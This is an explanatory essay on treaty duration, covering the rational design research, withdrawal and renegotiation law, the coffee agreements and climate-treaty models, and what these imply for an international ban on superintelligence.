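# When states choose fixed or indefinite treaty terms, and what this predicts for a ban on superintelligence

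## How treaties end, and what the design research set out to explain

A treaty's duration is how long it binds its parties, the states that have joined it. Some treaties have a fixed term and end on a stated date, or after a stated number of years, unless the parties extend them. Others have indefinite duration, which means only that the text contains no end date. Research on why states choose one or the other is fairly new. It took its present form in 2001, when the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that the clauses of treaties follow from the problems states are trying to solve. The main result of this research is that states tend to prefer a fixed term, with a new negotiation when it ends, if they cannot predict the distribution of gains over time (how the agreement's benefits and burdens will fall among its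 parties).

The result bears on whether states would sign an international ban on superintelligence with no end date. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. When a state signs such a ban, it may have no good way of knowing whether it is giving up a lead it would have kept or leaving a race it would have lost.

An open-ended ban is a prohibition on developing superintelligence that has no end date. It counts as open-ended even if parties may withdraw, or may lift it once a stated condition holds. A pause is a halt to AI development that its makers intend from the start to be temporary. If governments do nothing, a six-month pause lapses, while an open-ended ban continues.

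### Five ways to bend or end a treaty

When a treaty's fixed term runs out, its obligations end without anyone having to decide to end them. Helfer (2012) notes in *Terminating Treaties*, a survey of the law and practice of leaving treaties, that the International Coffee Agreements ran for five to seven years at a time and that their parties expected to renegotiate.

A renegotiation provision is any arrangement that obliges or allows the parties to negotiate new terms. It can be an expiry date or a scheduled review inside a treaty that has no end date. If a treaty expires without a new agreement, no treaty remains, which gives a stronger bargaining position to a party that could live without one. A failed review leaves the old terms in force, so a party that likes them doesn't have to agree to anything new.

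A withdrawal clause lets one party leave a treaty permanently. Most clauses require notice, usually six or twelve months, and the departing state must keep meeting its obligations until the notice period ends. If the treaty has many parties, the others normally remain bound to one another, while a treaty between two states ends when either leaves. Helfer describes clauses that permit exit at any time, clauses that bar it for an initial number of years, and clauses that allow it only at set intervals or on a particular occasion. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, a state that gives notice during an armed conflict stays bound at least until peace returns, so it cannot leave when it might most want to.

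An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation while remaining in the treaty. The standard example comes from world trade rules, which let a government facing a sudden spike in steel imports protect its industry while the rest of the agreement stays in force. Escape clauses seem poorly suited to a ban on superintelligence, because a government can remove an emergency tariff a year later but could not so easily undo a system it had built while the ban was suspended.

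Amendment changes a treaty's text while the treaty remains in force. The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, but according to Koremenos and colleagues, its designers allowed for a learning period. For the first thirty years, changing the treaty required unanimous consent. After that, any single state could press for renegotiation under majority rule.

Koremenos and colleagues call escape clauses "adaptive" flexibility, because they isolate an unusual case and leave the institution unchanged. Expiry and renegotiation are "transformative" because they reopen the bargain. The argument over fixed terms is mostly about the transformative kind.

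### Why an indefinite treaty is not irrevocable

The lack of an end date is a poor guide to how hard a treaty is to leave. The parties can end any treaty at any time if they all consent, and most treaties also let a single party withdraw. According to Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the average agreement has a withdrawal provision and no escape clause. The book shares its name and the abbreviation COIL with its underlying dataset, a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations. The 1997 convention against land mines has unlimited duration, but a party may withdraw if it fully explains its reasons. The 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences allowed withdrawal if "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". Under such clauses, the departing state generally decides for itself whether the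 condition is met.

Some treaties contain no exit clause. Helfer cites a 2010 study of 142 agreements in which 60 per cent had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that governs treaties between states, sets the default rule. Under its Article 56, a state cannot withdraw from (or "denounce") a treaty that has no provision for termination or withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow exit or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the departing state must give twelve months' notice.

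That wording was a compromise. Gerald Fitzmaurice, reporting in 1957 to the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the Convention, wanted to presume that a treaty without an exit clause lasted indefinitely and ended only by mutual agreement, with exceptions for treaties such as alliances and commercial treaties. His successor, Humphrey Waldock, preferred separate rules for different types of treaty. He would have let states leave trade treaties, alliances and agreements on technical cooperation, but he classed disarmament treaties with peace treaties and boundary settlements as treaties that continue in force indefinitely. His scheme divided the Commission, and Article 56 left the matter to each treaty's "nature", a term lawyers have argued over since.

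A superintelligence ban resembles a disarmament treaty more than a trade treaty, so if its drafters left out an exit clause, a government that tried to leave would probably have a weak legal case. This inference relies on an analogy with a draft that states never adopted, and Helfer considers it an open question whether Article 56 binds states outside the Convention as custom. The strict reading has at least one precedent. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could withdraw from it, and the UN Secretary-General held that North Korea needed the consent of every other party. In 2000 North Korea submitted its overdue report under the covenant.

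A state could try to leave a treaty by pleading that circumstances had changed, but Article 62 of the Convention, in the official text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980), allows this only under narrow conditions. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed, and the parties must not have foreseen it. The last condition would be awkward for a state that found, ten years into a ban, that restraint was hurting it more than its rivals, because all the parties would have worried about that possibility when they negotiated the ban.

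States do leave treaties, though not often. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, from only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral agreements in the pool (3.5 per cent). The count understates how much exit rights matter, because a threat to leave can also change how the other parties behave. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States used threats and actual departures to press for changes at the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, and later rejoined both.

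### What the rational design programme claims

Koremenos and colleagues start from the premise that states use international institutions to further their own goals and design them accordingly. In 2001, both realists and constructivists disputed this. Realists held that institutions merely reflect the power of their strongest members, while constructivists held that institutions play an independent role in spreading norms. Koremenos and colleagues replied to the realists that states would hardly fight so long over the wording of institutions that had no effect on outcomes.

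The programme assumes that states act on purpose, and that creating and running institutions takes resources. It also assumes a long enough "shadow of the future", meaning that states give enough weight to their later dealings with each other to have a reason to keep their word now. Finally, it assumes that states are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain gain to a gamble with the same average gain. Risk aversion matters a great deal for duration, because a government indifferent to risk would care far less about being locked into a deal that might turn against it, so long as the deal looked good on average.

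The research programme distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that a government may face. Uncertainty about behaviour means not knowing what others are doing, such as whether a party to a ban on biological weapons is complying. Uncertainty about preferences means not knowing what others want, such as whether India tested nuclear weapons to gain at Pakistan's expense or to defend itself against China. Uncertainty about the state of the world means not knowing future conditions or how an agreement will work, and all the parties typically share it. Several states claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and any settlement among them would have to cover oil whose quantity and future value nobody knows.

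The two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. In the framework, flexible terms help states cope with uncertainty about the world, but they do not reduce uncertainty about how other states will behave, since an expiry date does not expose a secret laboratory. So if governments hesitate over an AI ban mainly because they expect others to cheat, the research on fixed terms is much less useful to them than the research on inspection.

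Uncertainty about the world also differs from a distribution problem, in which states disagree over which of several possible agreements to choose because each favours different parties. In an example from Koremenos and colleagues, Canada and the United States know how many salmon there are off the West Coast but disagree over how to divide the catch. When Japan and the United States jointly develop a missile defence, they have agreed to share the findings but do not know whether there will be any. Many real cases involve both problems. A fishing agreement that runs for years, for example, must divide a catch whose size nobody can predict. If everyone knew which country would otherwise reach superintelligence first, a ban would have an obvious loser, and negotiators would face a pure distribution problem. They could pay that country to join, coerce it, or go without it. If nobody knows which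 country would get there first, the problem is uncertainty, and the theory of fixed terms applies.

The framework does not cover cases in which nobody can list the possible outcomes or assign them probabilities, and this limit matters a good deal here. In the project's concluding article, *Rational Design* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal accept the constructivist Alexander Wendt's criticism that by "uncertainty" they mean a known set of outcomes with probabilities attached. They reply that states do not create extensive institutions when they understand so little, and that much of negotiation consists of reaching a shared understanding of the problem before anyone signs.

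### The three flexibility conjectures

The programme offers its predictions as conjectures, because its founders did not derive them formally from a single model. Three concern flexibility.

Flexibility rises with uncertainty about the state of the world. A state that locks itself into a treaty may end up worse off than it expected, but if it refuses to sign, it forgoes the benefits of cooperating. Being able to adjust the terms later makes signing less risky. However, where uncertainty is high and the expected benefits are low, Koremenos and colleagues expect risk-averse states to stay out of rigid institutions. Flexible terms become important under milder conditions, when states are less unsure and have more to gain. In Koremenos's own model, renegotiation is also worth less when other influences on outcomes, called noise, make it hard to tell what the agreement itself caused.

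Flexibility also rises with the severity of the distribution problem, even when there is no uncertainty about the agreement. The reasoning builds on the political scientist James Fearon's point that the more states care about the future, the easier a deal is to enforce but the harder it is to reach, because they bargain harder over terms that will affect them for longer. A series of shorter agreements lowers the stakes of each negotiation.

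Treaties with more parties are less flexible. Renegotiation among many states is slow and difficult, and each state can withhold agreement to demand a larger share of the benefits. Commodity agreements with forty or so members come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G-7. Withdrawal clauses may be an exception, because one state can leave without reopening the terms for everyone else.

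These conjectures give mixed predictions for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Uncertainty about who would gain, and disputes over who should, favour flexible terms, but a membership of a hundred or more states counts against them. An indefinite treaty can also be flexible if it has a workable withdrawal clause, and the same founding article predicts other responses to uncertainty about the world, including vetoes for individual states and joint bodies that gather information. So even if all the conjectures are correct, uncertain states might not need a fixed term.

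### The case to be decided

Supporters of fixed terms can argue that cautious governments joining an open-ended ban would be accepting a risk of unknown length. A ban of, say, ten years would limit what any of them could lose and let them see how restraint was working before they committed again. On this view, governments will mostly refuse if they are asked for a permanent commitment at the outset.

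The argument against a fixed term is that an end date gives every party to the ban a reason to prepare for it. Restraint is worth little to a state unless its rivals keep to the exact terms. Koremenos and colleagues themselves credit a study of environmental agreements by Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach with showing that states will accept more rigid rules in that situation. A withdrawal clause also already provides some of the insurance that a fixed term would.

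These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether the treaty data link uncertainty about gains to fixed terms, even after accounting for other explanations. The second is what durations states chose when they limited weapons, the closest they have come to banning superintelligence, and how well those choices held up. The third, whether AI meets the theory's conditions, is probably the hardest to answer, because the theory requires governments that share the same uncertainty, can roughly estimate the odds of each outcome, and can expect to learn something useful before the term ends.

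## The case for fixed terms: insurance and learning under uncertainty

Koremenos has built two formal models of why states would want a treaty to expire when they cannot tell who will gain from it. In the learning model of 2001, states are unsure how the treaty itself will work, and they learn this from experience with it. In the insurance model of 2005, events outside the treaty keep changing who gains, and an end date protects each state from being stuck with terms that have become unfavorable.

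Both models predict that uncertainty leads to fixed terms, but they disagree about what should come after the first term. In the learning model, states need one trial period and can then commit for good, so a ban on superintelligence could become permanent after its first term. In the insurance model, states are exposed to repeated shocks and need to keep renegotiating, so governments would have to negotiate the ban afresh every few years.

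### Learning how a treaty works

Koremenos set out the learning model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). She treats a treaty as what economists call an experience good, something whose quality the buyer learns only by using it.

Her illustration is a joint research venture between two states with equal bargaining power. They know it will earn $25 billion in total. They invest equal amounts and expect $12.5 billion each, but neither knows whose industries will make better use of the technology. Once the venture is running, the first state's national income is $1.05 trillion instead of the $1 trillion it had expected. Some of the extra $50 billion may come from the venture and some from good weather and a farming boom. The state cannot separate the two exactly, but its estimates improve over time.

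In symbols, the treaty yields a known total gain *g*. The first state expects a share *m* and the second expects the rest. If we set aside what each would have had anyway, their results in a given period are:

- First state: *m* + *e* + *u*₁
- Second state: *g* − (*m* + *e*) + *u*₂

Here *e* is the gap between the division the states expected and the one they get. It is set when the treaty begins and never changes. The *u* terms are noise, drawn anew each period. The states see only the totals and must work out *e* from them. One state's gain from *e* is the other's loss, so a state that learns its own position also learns its partner's. Koremenos measures uncertainty about the treaty by the variance of *e*, which reflects how far the actual division could stray from the expected one.

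The model rests on seven assumptions. Koremenos explains what would happen without six of them:

| Assumption | What states would do without it |
|---|---|
| States care about the future | They would not bother to make treaties |
| States are risk-averse | They would always choose indefinite duration, to save the cost of renegotiating |
| Future conditions are uncertain | They would have nothing to learn, and would again choose indefinite duration |
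| A treaty that provides for every contingency costs too much to write | They would write one and never need to renegotiate |
| Negotiating and renegotiating are costly | They would renegotiate whenever they learned something, so all treaties would be short |
| Breaking a treaty is costly | They would often break indefinite treaties instead of agreeing on fixed terms |

The remaining assumption is that states start with the same beliefs about what they do not know and revise them by the rules of probability as results come in.

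The simplest version has two periods. The states can sign one treaty covering both, sign for one period and negotiate again before the next, or sign nothing. A one-period treaty expires before they renegotiate, so if they fail to agree, they have no treaty. Koremenos assumes that their relative bargaining power has not changed, so the new terms restore the division they originally expected. In the research venture, the state whose industry had done better would put up more of the money in the next round.

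Renegotiation should therefore be more valuable when states are more uncertain about the treaty, because risk-averse states gain more from undoing a bad division and because a large effect is easier to distinguish from noise. More noise should reduce this value, because states cannot correct a treaty well if they cannot tell what it did.

### What a reset is worth

An example with invented numbers, not Koremenos's own, shows the size of these effects. Two states share 10 units in each period. The treaty will divide the units either 8 to 2 or 2 to 8, with equal chance, and the first period's division persists in the second. Each state's utility is the square root of what it receives, so each extra unit matters less the more a state already has. This makes the states risk-averse.

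Before signing, each state's expected utility from the second period, if nobody resets the terms, is (√8 + √2)/2, or about 2.12. That is the utility of 4.5 units for certain. If the states reset the division to 5 and 5, each gets 5 units for certain, so the reset is worth 0.5 units to each. Planning a reset is worthwhile if each state has to give up less than 0.5 units for it. If the possible divisions are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, the gamble is worth only 4 certain units and the reset is worth 1. A state indifferent to risk would value either gamble at 5 units and would give up nothing for a reset.

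These values apply before anyone knows who will win. After the first period, the state receiving 8 would much rather keep the old terms. It accepts 5 because the treaty has expired and the alternative is no treaty.

Suppose the states have only a noisy signal of which one is winning, and the signal is right 75 per cent of the time. If it points to the first state, that state's expected gain is 6.5 units and its partner's is 3.5. A transfer of 1.5 units makes the two equal on average. The transfer narrows the gap when the signal is right, but when the signal is wrong, it leaves a state that had only 2 units with 0.5. This risk cuts the value of the reset from 0.5 units to about 0.04. A smaller transfer of 1 unit does better, but the reset is still worth less than 0.09. States that would find a renegotiation worthwhile if they could see the results clearly might reasonably skip it when they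 can't.

Koremenos's simulations show the same pattern. In the 2001 article, each state starts with 20 units, and the treaty adds 8 in total, which the states expect to share equally. The actual division may differ from this by 2 units in either direction. When a deviation in each direction has a probability of 0.3, one long treaty does slightly better than a renegotiated one. As that probability rises towards 0.5, the renegotiated treaty overtakes it. Adding noise puts the long treaty ahead again.

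The choice of duration makes little difference in these simulations, partly because even the unlucky state receives 2 of the 8 units, so neither state can end up worse off for having signed. Expected utility stays between roughly 5.40 and 5.44 under either kind of treaty, compared with 5.1 to 5.2 without one. The stakes are higher where a state could lose outright. Koremenos also warns that greater uncertainty, while making a fixed term more attractive than an indefinite one, makes states more likely to sign nothing. Summaries of her result tend to leave this out. Renegotiation cannot give back what a state lost in the first period, and it does not correct every bad outcome afterwards.

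### One trial term, then a permanent treaty

Koremenos also describes a version with no final period. The states can decline to sign, sign an indefinite treaty at once, or sign for one fixed term and follow it with an indefinite treaty. They have no reason to plan a series of fixed terms, because once they know *e* they have nothing more to learn. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, her main case, was designed roughly like the third option.

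In this version, noise still makes a fixed term less worthwhile, but if states do choose one, noise makes it longer, because they need more observations before they can judge. In the example above, states that waited for three independent signals and followed the majority would identify the winner about 84 per cent of the time, instead of 75 per cent with one. So on this model, a short trial of a treaty whose effects are hard to see is close to the worst choice, because the states would have to renegotiate with little new information.

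Several complications strengthen the case for a fixed term. States may not know whether the treaty will produce any overall gain, and an expiry date lets them leave a failed treaty without breaking a promise. They may also care about doing better than their rivals, not only about doing well. Koremenos argues that such states would choose renegotiation more often, since any departure from the agreed division hurts them more. Finally, a state that could lose heavily will want a shorter commitment than one that could not, even if both expect the same gain on average.

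Fixed terms are less attractive when a treaty can shift power between its parties. A state that has done well out of the treaty may bargain harder when it expires, so that renegotiation no longer restores the original division of gains. Koremenos accepts this but leaves it out of her model, partly for simplicity and partly because the resources at stake are sometimes small compared with a state's whole economy. The second reason is fair for a research venture or a commodity agreement, but much weaker for a treaty about a technology that could decide which states are powerful.

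The model also assumes that learning helps the parties stay together. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements that any party can leave at any moment, and in which the parties discover only through disputes whom the agreement favours. A party that learns it is losing has a reason to leave, whereas it might have stayed if it were still unsure. Koremenos avoids this problem by assuming that leaving carries a penalty and that the parties will rebalance the deal when the term ends. If they can't rebalance it, because what they are dividing cannot be shared or compensated for, the losing party may leave once it learns that it is losing.

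### Insurance against outside events

A trial period does not help if the division of gains keeps changing. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, argues that states may refuse to sign a treaty if they expect unpredictable events to change what they get from it. A fixed term insures them against such shocks by limiting how long they can be stuck with a bad deal. Her model predicts that states will use fixed terms more when uncertainty is greater and when they are more risk-averse, and less when renegotiation costs more. She reports that a random sample of treaties supports these predictions.

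She had already noted the difference in a footnote to the 2001 article. Economic agreements often face repeated shocks, she wrote, so their members cannot learn the division of gains once and for all. Some governments respond with a series of fixed-term agreements, and her example was the finance ministers of the G5, a group of five large economies. When there are many members, renegotiation may be too burdensome, and states may instead set up an institution that can adjust the terms, as they did with the International Monetary Fund. Wars and banking panics require an escape clause instead.

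To explain how long each term should be, Koremenos borrows a basic trade-off from the economics of contracts. A longer contract spreads the cost of negotiating over more years, but it also binds the parties for longer to a deal that may no longer suit them.

Some more invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that two states each receive 5 units a year at the start of a term, and that every year some outside event moves 1 unit from one to the other, with equal chance in either direction. The shifts accumulate, so the risk each state bears grows with the time since the last negotiation. A standard approximation (again not Koremenos's own) gives the best length of term as

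*T* = 2√(*k* / *r*σ²)

where *k* is what each negotiation costs a state, σ² is the variance of the yearly shift, and *r* measures risk aversion, which is about 0.1 for the square-root utility used earlier. If a negotiation costs 0.4 units, the best term is about four years. If each yearly shift is 2 units instead of 1, it falls to about two years. If the shifts stay at 1 unit but negotiating costs four times as much, it rises to about eight. When negotiation is expensive enough, the best term becomes so long that an indefinite treaty is the sensible choice.

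American food aid to Taiwan fits the insurance model well. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes four agreements the two governments made between 1957 and 1967. Cotton was a major export in all of them, but tobacco and tallow dropped out of some, and the total value rose, fell and rose again as supply and demand changed. The cooperation lasted a decade through these short agreements, and nothing in this history suggests that the two governments were working towards permanent terms.

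### The coffee agreements

The best-known case is coffee. In the early 1960s growers were producing far more than they could sell at a profitable price. Bilder, a member of the US delegation, describes the 1962 negotiations in *The International Coffee Agreement*. More than a dozen countries earned between 30 and 80 per cent of their foreign exchange from coffee, and he estimated that a one-cent fall in the price cost Latin America about $45 million a year. The obvious remedy was to limit exports by giving each exporting country a quota. Importing countries would help enforce the quotas by refusing coffee from other members that lacked a certificate of origin.

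Dividing up the quotas was the hard part. Brazil grew about half the world's coffee, and Colombia was a distant second. According to Koremenos, these established producers wanted to lock in their dominance. Many African states, whose production and sales were growing fast, wanted quotas that could change. Quotas also determined votes within the agreement, so every exporter had another reason to fight over them.

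The negotiators set quotas for five years, with Brazil getting 39.2 per cent of the total. The members changed the distribution in the agreements of 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by the last Brazil's share had fallen to 30.8 per cent. Koremenos believes that the quarrel would have been intractable without a limited term. Nobody can test that directly, but the earlier history gives it some support. Bilder records that a more modest coffee agreement of 1959 was extended by one year in 1960, 1961 and 1962, so these governments were already used to short commitments.

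The life cycle of coffee trees also made permanent quotas unattractive. Bilder notes that a coffee tree takes three to five years to start bearing and then produces for twenty-five to forty. Negotiators setting a permanent quota would have had to predict decades of planting, but with a five-year term they could account for new trees at about the time their crop reached the market.

This looks more like insurance than learning. The exporters expected production to keep changing, and bargaining strength to change with it. They were not waiting to learn a fixed fact about how quotas worked. Koremenos (2002), in *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power*, treats coffee as a case of unpredictable shocks to relative power, which she had left out of the learning model. Each new agreement could recognise the current balance of power instead of restoring the old one.

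The same prospect affects how hard a treaty should be to leave. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to grow stronger gives up some of its future power to demand better terms when it agrees to make exit difficult. By that logic, the African exporters had good reason to resist permanent quotas. Brazil's acceptance is more surprising, and probably came about because Brazil badly needed some agreement, as coffee brought in about half of its foreign exchange.

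The coffee agreements are better evidence that fixed terms can hold a coalition together than that the coalition will achieve its purpose. Foli (1995), in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*, observes that each agreement improved on the one before, but that none kept prices stable for long. Koremenos is more favourable, arguing that the United States joined mainly to keep its Latin American neighbours on its side in the Cold War, and that a quarter of a century of agreements had solved the problem by the time the arrangement ended. The United States left when one of the fixed terms expired. By then the agreements may have served Washington's purpose, though not that of growers who still depended on the quota.

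Renegotiation can also fail. Bilder mentions a related case, the International Sugar Agreement of 1958, which had a five-year term but set export quotas for only the first three years. Its members could not agree on new quotas, so the old ones lapsed in 1961, leaving the agreement with little practical effect for its last two years. In the models, states weigh the risk of such a failure when they sign.

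### Why a shorter promise can be more credible

A state that signs for five years may be as serious as one that signs for ever, and a five-year agreement that ends after five years hasn't failed. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that American agreements made as formal treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements, which don't go through the Senate's treaty procedure, and he took this as a sign of stronger commitment. Koremenos replied in 2019 that Nyarko had ignored how long the parties meant their agreements to last.

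Her larger point is that a promise is credible only if the state will still want to keep it when circumstances change. Suppose that a treaty has turned out badly for one party, which now gets 2 units a year but could get 3 outside. Suppose too that breaking the treaty would cost it 4 units in lost reputation and retaliation. If three years remain, staying costs it 3 units in total, so it does better to wait for the treaty to expire. If ten years remain, staying costs 10 and it does better to break its word. The same government with the same grievance keeps the short promise and breaks the long one. (These numbers are invented too, but the reasoning is that of the 2001 article, in which Koremenos argues that states rarely break treaties partly because they have chosen durations that spare them the temptation.)

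She also points out that a long commitment may be shallow. The United States has ratified indefinite human rights treaties that required little change in its behaviour, whereas the fixed-term coffee agreements committed a government that believed in free markets to enforcing a cartel. If governments can vary both how long they are bound and how much they must do, some will agree to be bound permanently because they have to do so little.

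Fixed terms may also help with a problem that Fearon (1998) models in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. States first bargain over a deal and then enforce it, and caring about the future makes the deal easier to enforce but harder to reach. Koremenos suggests that a chain of fixed terms makes the bargaining easier without weakening the enforcement, because a state that cheats during one term can still expect punishment in the next.

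As she acknowledges, this works only if states think another term is likely. In the last years of a treaty that everyone expects to lapse, the threat to withhold later cooperation has little force. The credibility argument is therefore strongest for arrangements like those on food aid and coffee, where the parties expected to keep dealing with each other whatever happened to any particular agreement. It applies much less to a treaty whose expiry might end cooperation.

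### Do states dislike risk?

Both models need states to be risk-averse, which for an economist means preferring $100 for certain to an even chance of $0 or $200.

O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, objects that this definition usually makes no sense for the things states want. Comparing a gamble with its average requires calculating the average, which is only possible on a scale where equal steps mean equal amounts, such as money, tonnes of wheat or numbers of unemployed people. A decision to sign a treaty or join an alliance normally involves several aims, some of which can't be measured. There is no agreed midpoint between winning a war and losing one, so there is no fact about whether a leader prefers the midpoint to the gamble.

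The difficulty remains even when good scales exist, because there may be several. O'Neill imagines someone investing $10,000 for ten years at an uncertain rate of interest. With the same preferences, the investor can count as risk-seeking if we measure the outcome by the interest rate and risk-averse if we measure it by the final sum. Risk aversion in this sense is a relation between a person's choices and the scale an analyst uses, not a trait of the person.

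This objection does little damage to the case for fixed terms where states are dividing something countable. Coffee quotas are measured in bags and export earnings in dollars, so we can meaningfully say that an exporter prefers a guaranteed middling share to a gamble between a large one and a small one. But Koremenos also allows the outcome in her learning model to be "some measure of military security". The objection is more serious there, because nobody has a unit of security that would let a government calculate the average of dominance and subordination.

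Part of the argument does not need a scale. The reset in the worked example depends on whether each state would prefer a particular compromise for certain or an even chance of being the winner or the loser, and a government can answer that without measuring anything. But the answer depends on the compromise because, as O'Neill points out, anyone will choose a sure thing over a gamble if the sure thing is attractive enough. An analyst therefore has to show a preference for the compromise case by case, and cannot infer it from a general belief that states are cautious. The choice of a fixed term also does not prove that a state was risk-averse, since it may have had other reasons to expect more from the shorter treaty.

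O'Neill offers two replacement definitions of risk aversion. The comparative one matches the possible outcomes for two parties and compares how much caution their utilities reflect. It can show that one state is more risk-averse than another, but not that either is risk-averse in itself. This is enough for the prediction that more cautious states will choose fixed terms more often, which is close to how Koremenos phrased her claim in 2005, but not for the claim that states in general will want them.

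O'Neill's other definition of risk aversion suits decisions with several aims. One gamble offers an even chance of winning both a car and a boat or neither, while another offers an even chance of winning only the car or only the boat. The odds of getting each item are the same in both gambles, but the second guarantees one of them, and someone who prefers it for that reason is risk-averse. A treaty can resemble the first gamble if a state's security and prosperity will either both turn out well under it or both turn out badly. A government that is risk-averse in this sense would want some way out, and a fixed term provides one.

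The learning model assumes that states know the odds of each outcome, a limit Wendt also found in the wider programme. Wendt's essay, however, cites the economist Ronald Heiner, who argues that people who do not understand a problem well enough to calculate tend to make mistakes when they keep adjusting to new information. They may do better, Heiner argues, by adopting a simple rule and sticking to it.

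Wendt finds the programme's treatment of uncertainty generally persuasive in its case studies, but notes that most of them concern economics. He suspects that rigid rules make more sense in fields such as human rights, where states care more about what conduct is acceptable, and he puts security somewhere in between. On this reasoning, governments that could not estimate their odds of gaining or losing from a ban on superintelligence might prefer a plain prohibition to one they had promised to reconsider.

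## The case for indefinite duration: commitment, bargaining and investment

Coffee exporters could accept a quota they disliked because it would lapse in five years. But an expiry date can also make a treaty less useful to other parties, who may be spending money or giving up weapons because they expect it to last. Most arguments for indefinite duration concern how governments behave when they expect a treaty to end.

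### Binding the next government

A government that wants a policy to outlast it can put the policy in a treaty. For example, a government that welcomes foreign investors may sign an investment treaty so that a later government can't easily seize their property. Political scientists call this tying one's hands. The government gives up some freedom of action, which gives other states more reason to believe its promises.

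Treaties bind later governments partly because courts may enforce them. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of economic models of climate agreements, notes that a treaty ratified by the United States becomes law there, so a state such as California could sue the federal government for breaking it. A government that breaks a treaty may also lose its reputation and the cooperation of other countries.

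A later government that opposes an indefinite treaty must give public notice to withdraw and take the blame for the consequences. If the treaty instead has a fixed term that ends while that government is in office, the government only has to decline to renew it.

This risk builds up over time. Take an invented example in which two states sign a five-year treaty. Each time it expires, each government has a 90 per cent chance of wanting another term, independently of every other decision. Both will want one 81 per cent of the time. To last twenty-five years, the treaty must be renewed four times, and the chance of that is about 43 per cent. Those odds would discourage a government that was thinking of closing an expensive programme for good.

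The best reply is that an indefinite treaty may not bind a hostile successor either. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, in 2011. Indefinite duration therefore protects a treaty mainly against successors who are indifferent to it, since determined opponents can leave unless the consequences deter them. Elections also affect a treaty before anyone signs it. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt 2018) models talks in which one government may lose an election before the talks finish, and any deal made before the vote is the basis for later renegotiation. The threat of replacement can make the talks more likely to succeed or cause them to fail, depending on the conflicts of interest between the governments and the voters.

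### The cost of negotiating again

Governments that choose a fixed term will have to negotiate again, and they may disagree about the length of the next term as well as its contents. Kyoto's first set of emission limits covered the five years to 2012. The parties then disagreed over whether the next set should last five years or eight. According to Harstad, they settled on eight so that the second set would end when they expected pledges under the Paris Agreement to take effect.

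Renewal becomes harder as more states have to consent. If a renewal requires ten governments and each is 95 per cent likely to agree, all ten agree about 60 per cent of the time. With thirty governments the figure is about 21 per cent. The conjecture that treaties with more parties are less flexible rests on this difficulty, but the original evidence for it was thin. Koremenos and colleagues reported support from only one of the eight case studies in their project.

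A treaty's members may not need every state to join, though, and a state that fears exclusion has less reason to hold out. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* gives the example of the talks on the Single European Act. When negotiations with Britain stalled, French and German leaders raised the prospect of a free trade area of their own.

That threat works only if the other states can do without the reluctant one. A superintelligence ban would be worth much less to its members if it left out a country that leads in AI development, so such a country, unlike most others, could delay a renewal without much fear that the rest would go ahead without it.

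### Investment before an expiry date

Some treaties succeed only if their parties invest in complying with them. Harstad's climate models show how an approaching renegotiation can discourage this.

In the models, each country gets energy by burning fossil fuels or building renewable capacity. It benefits from the energy it uses, pays for the capacity it builds, and suffers from the greenhouse gases that all countries have emitted. The treaty limits emissions but leaves investment to each government, partly because outsiders would find investment hard to verify.

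Suppose two countries negotiate emission allowances after investing in renewable energy. One has built 6 units of capacity and the other 2. In Harstad's model, they bargain their way to equal energy use, say 10 units each, so the first country gets an emission allowance of only 4 units while the second gets 8. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because a party that has already spent its money bargains from a weaker position. Both countries expect this, so they build less renewable capacity.

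If the countries fix their allowances before investing, the hold-up problem goes away for a time. A country that builds another unit of capacity can use another unit of energy without having to share the gain. But the capacity outlasts the term, so the problem returns as the term runs out.

The effect grows with the number of treaty members. Let *k* be the cost of a unit of capacity and *s* the share of its value that survives into the next period, after discounting. Building a unit now saves some building later, so its true cost is *k*(1 − *s*). Just before the treaty expires, however, each country expects the next negotiation to spread the surviving value across all *n* members, so it behaves as if the cost were *k*(1 − *s*/*n*). If *s* is 0.8, the true cost is 0.2*k*, but a country acts as if it were 0.6*k* in a two-member treaty and 0.92*k* in a ten-member treaty.

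In *Climate Contracts*, Harstad (2012) finds that countries invest too little when a contract is short or close to its end. He concludes that emissions limits should be stricter in both cases, to push governments into investing. A later survey adds that a series of short agreements may leave countries worse off than no agreement, because each country expects the next deal to ease the climate problem and so sees less point in building its own capacity. This is more likely when there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting.

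However, when Harstad adds random shocks to the amount of greenhouse gas, limits set today become less suitable over time, and a fixed term becomes the better choice once the shocks are large enough. That threshold depends partly on the number of countries, *n*, through the factor (1 − 1/*n*)², which is 0.25 for two countries and about 0.98 for a hundred. All else equal, the variance of the shocks has to be about four times as high in a treaty with a hundred countries as in one with two before an end date is worthwhile.

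The trade-off is close to the one in Koremenos's insurance model, with lost investment in place of the burden of negotiating. But the countries in Harstad's model are identical, and a shock to the climate affects them all equally. His result concerns a rule that may go out of date for everyone, which is a milder problem than a rule that may turn out to favour a rival.

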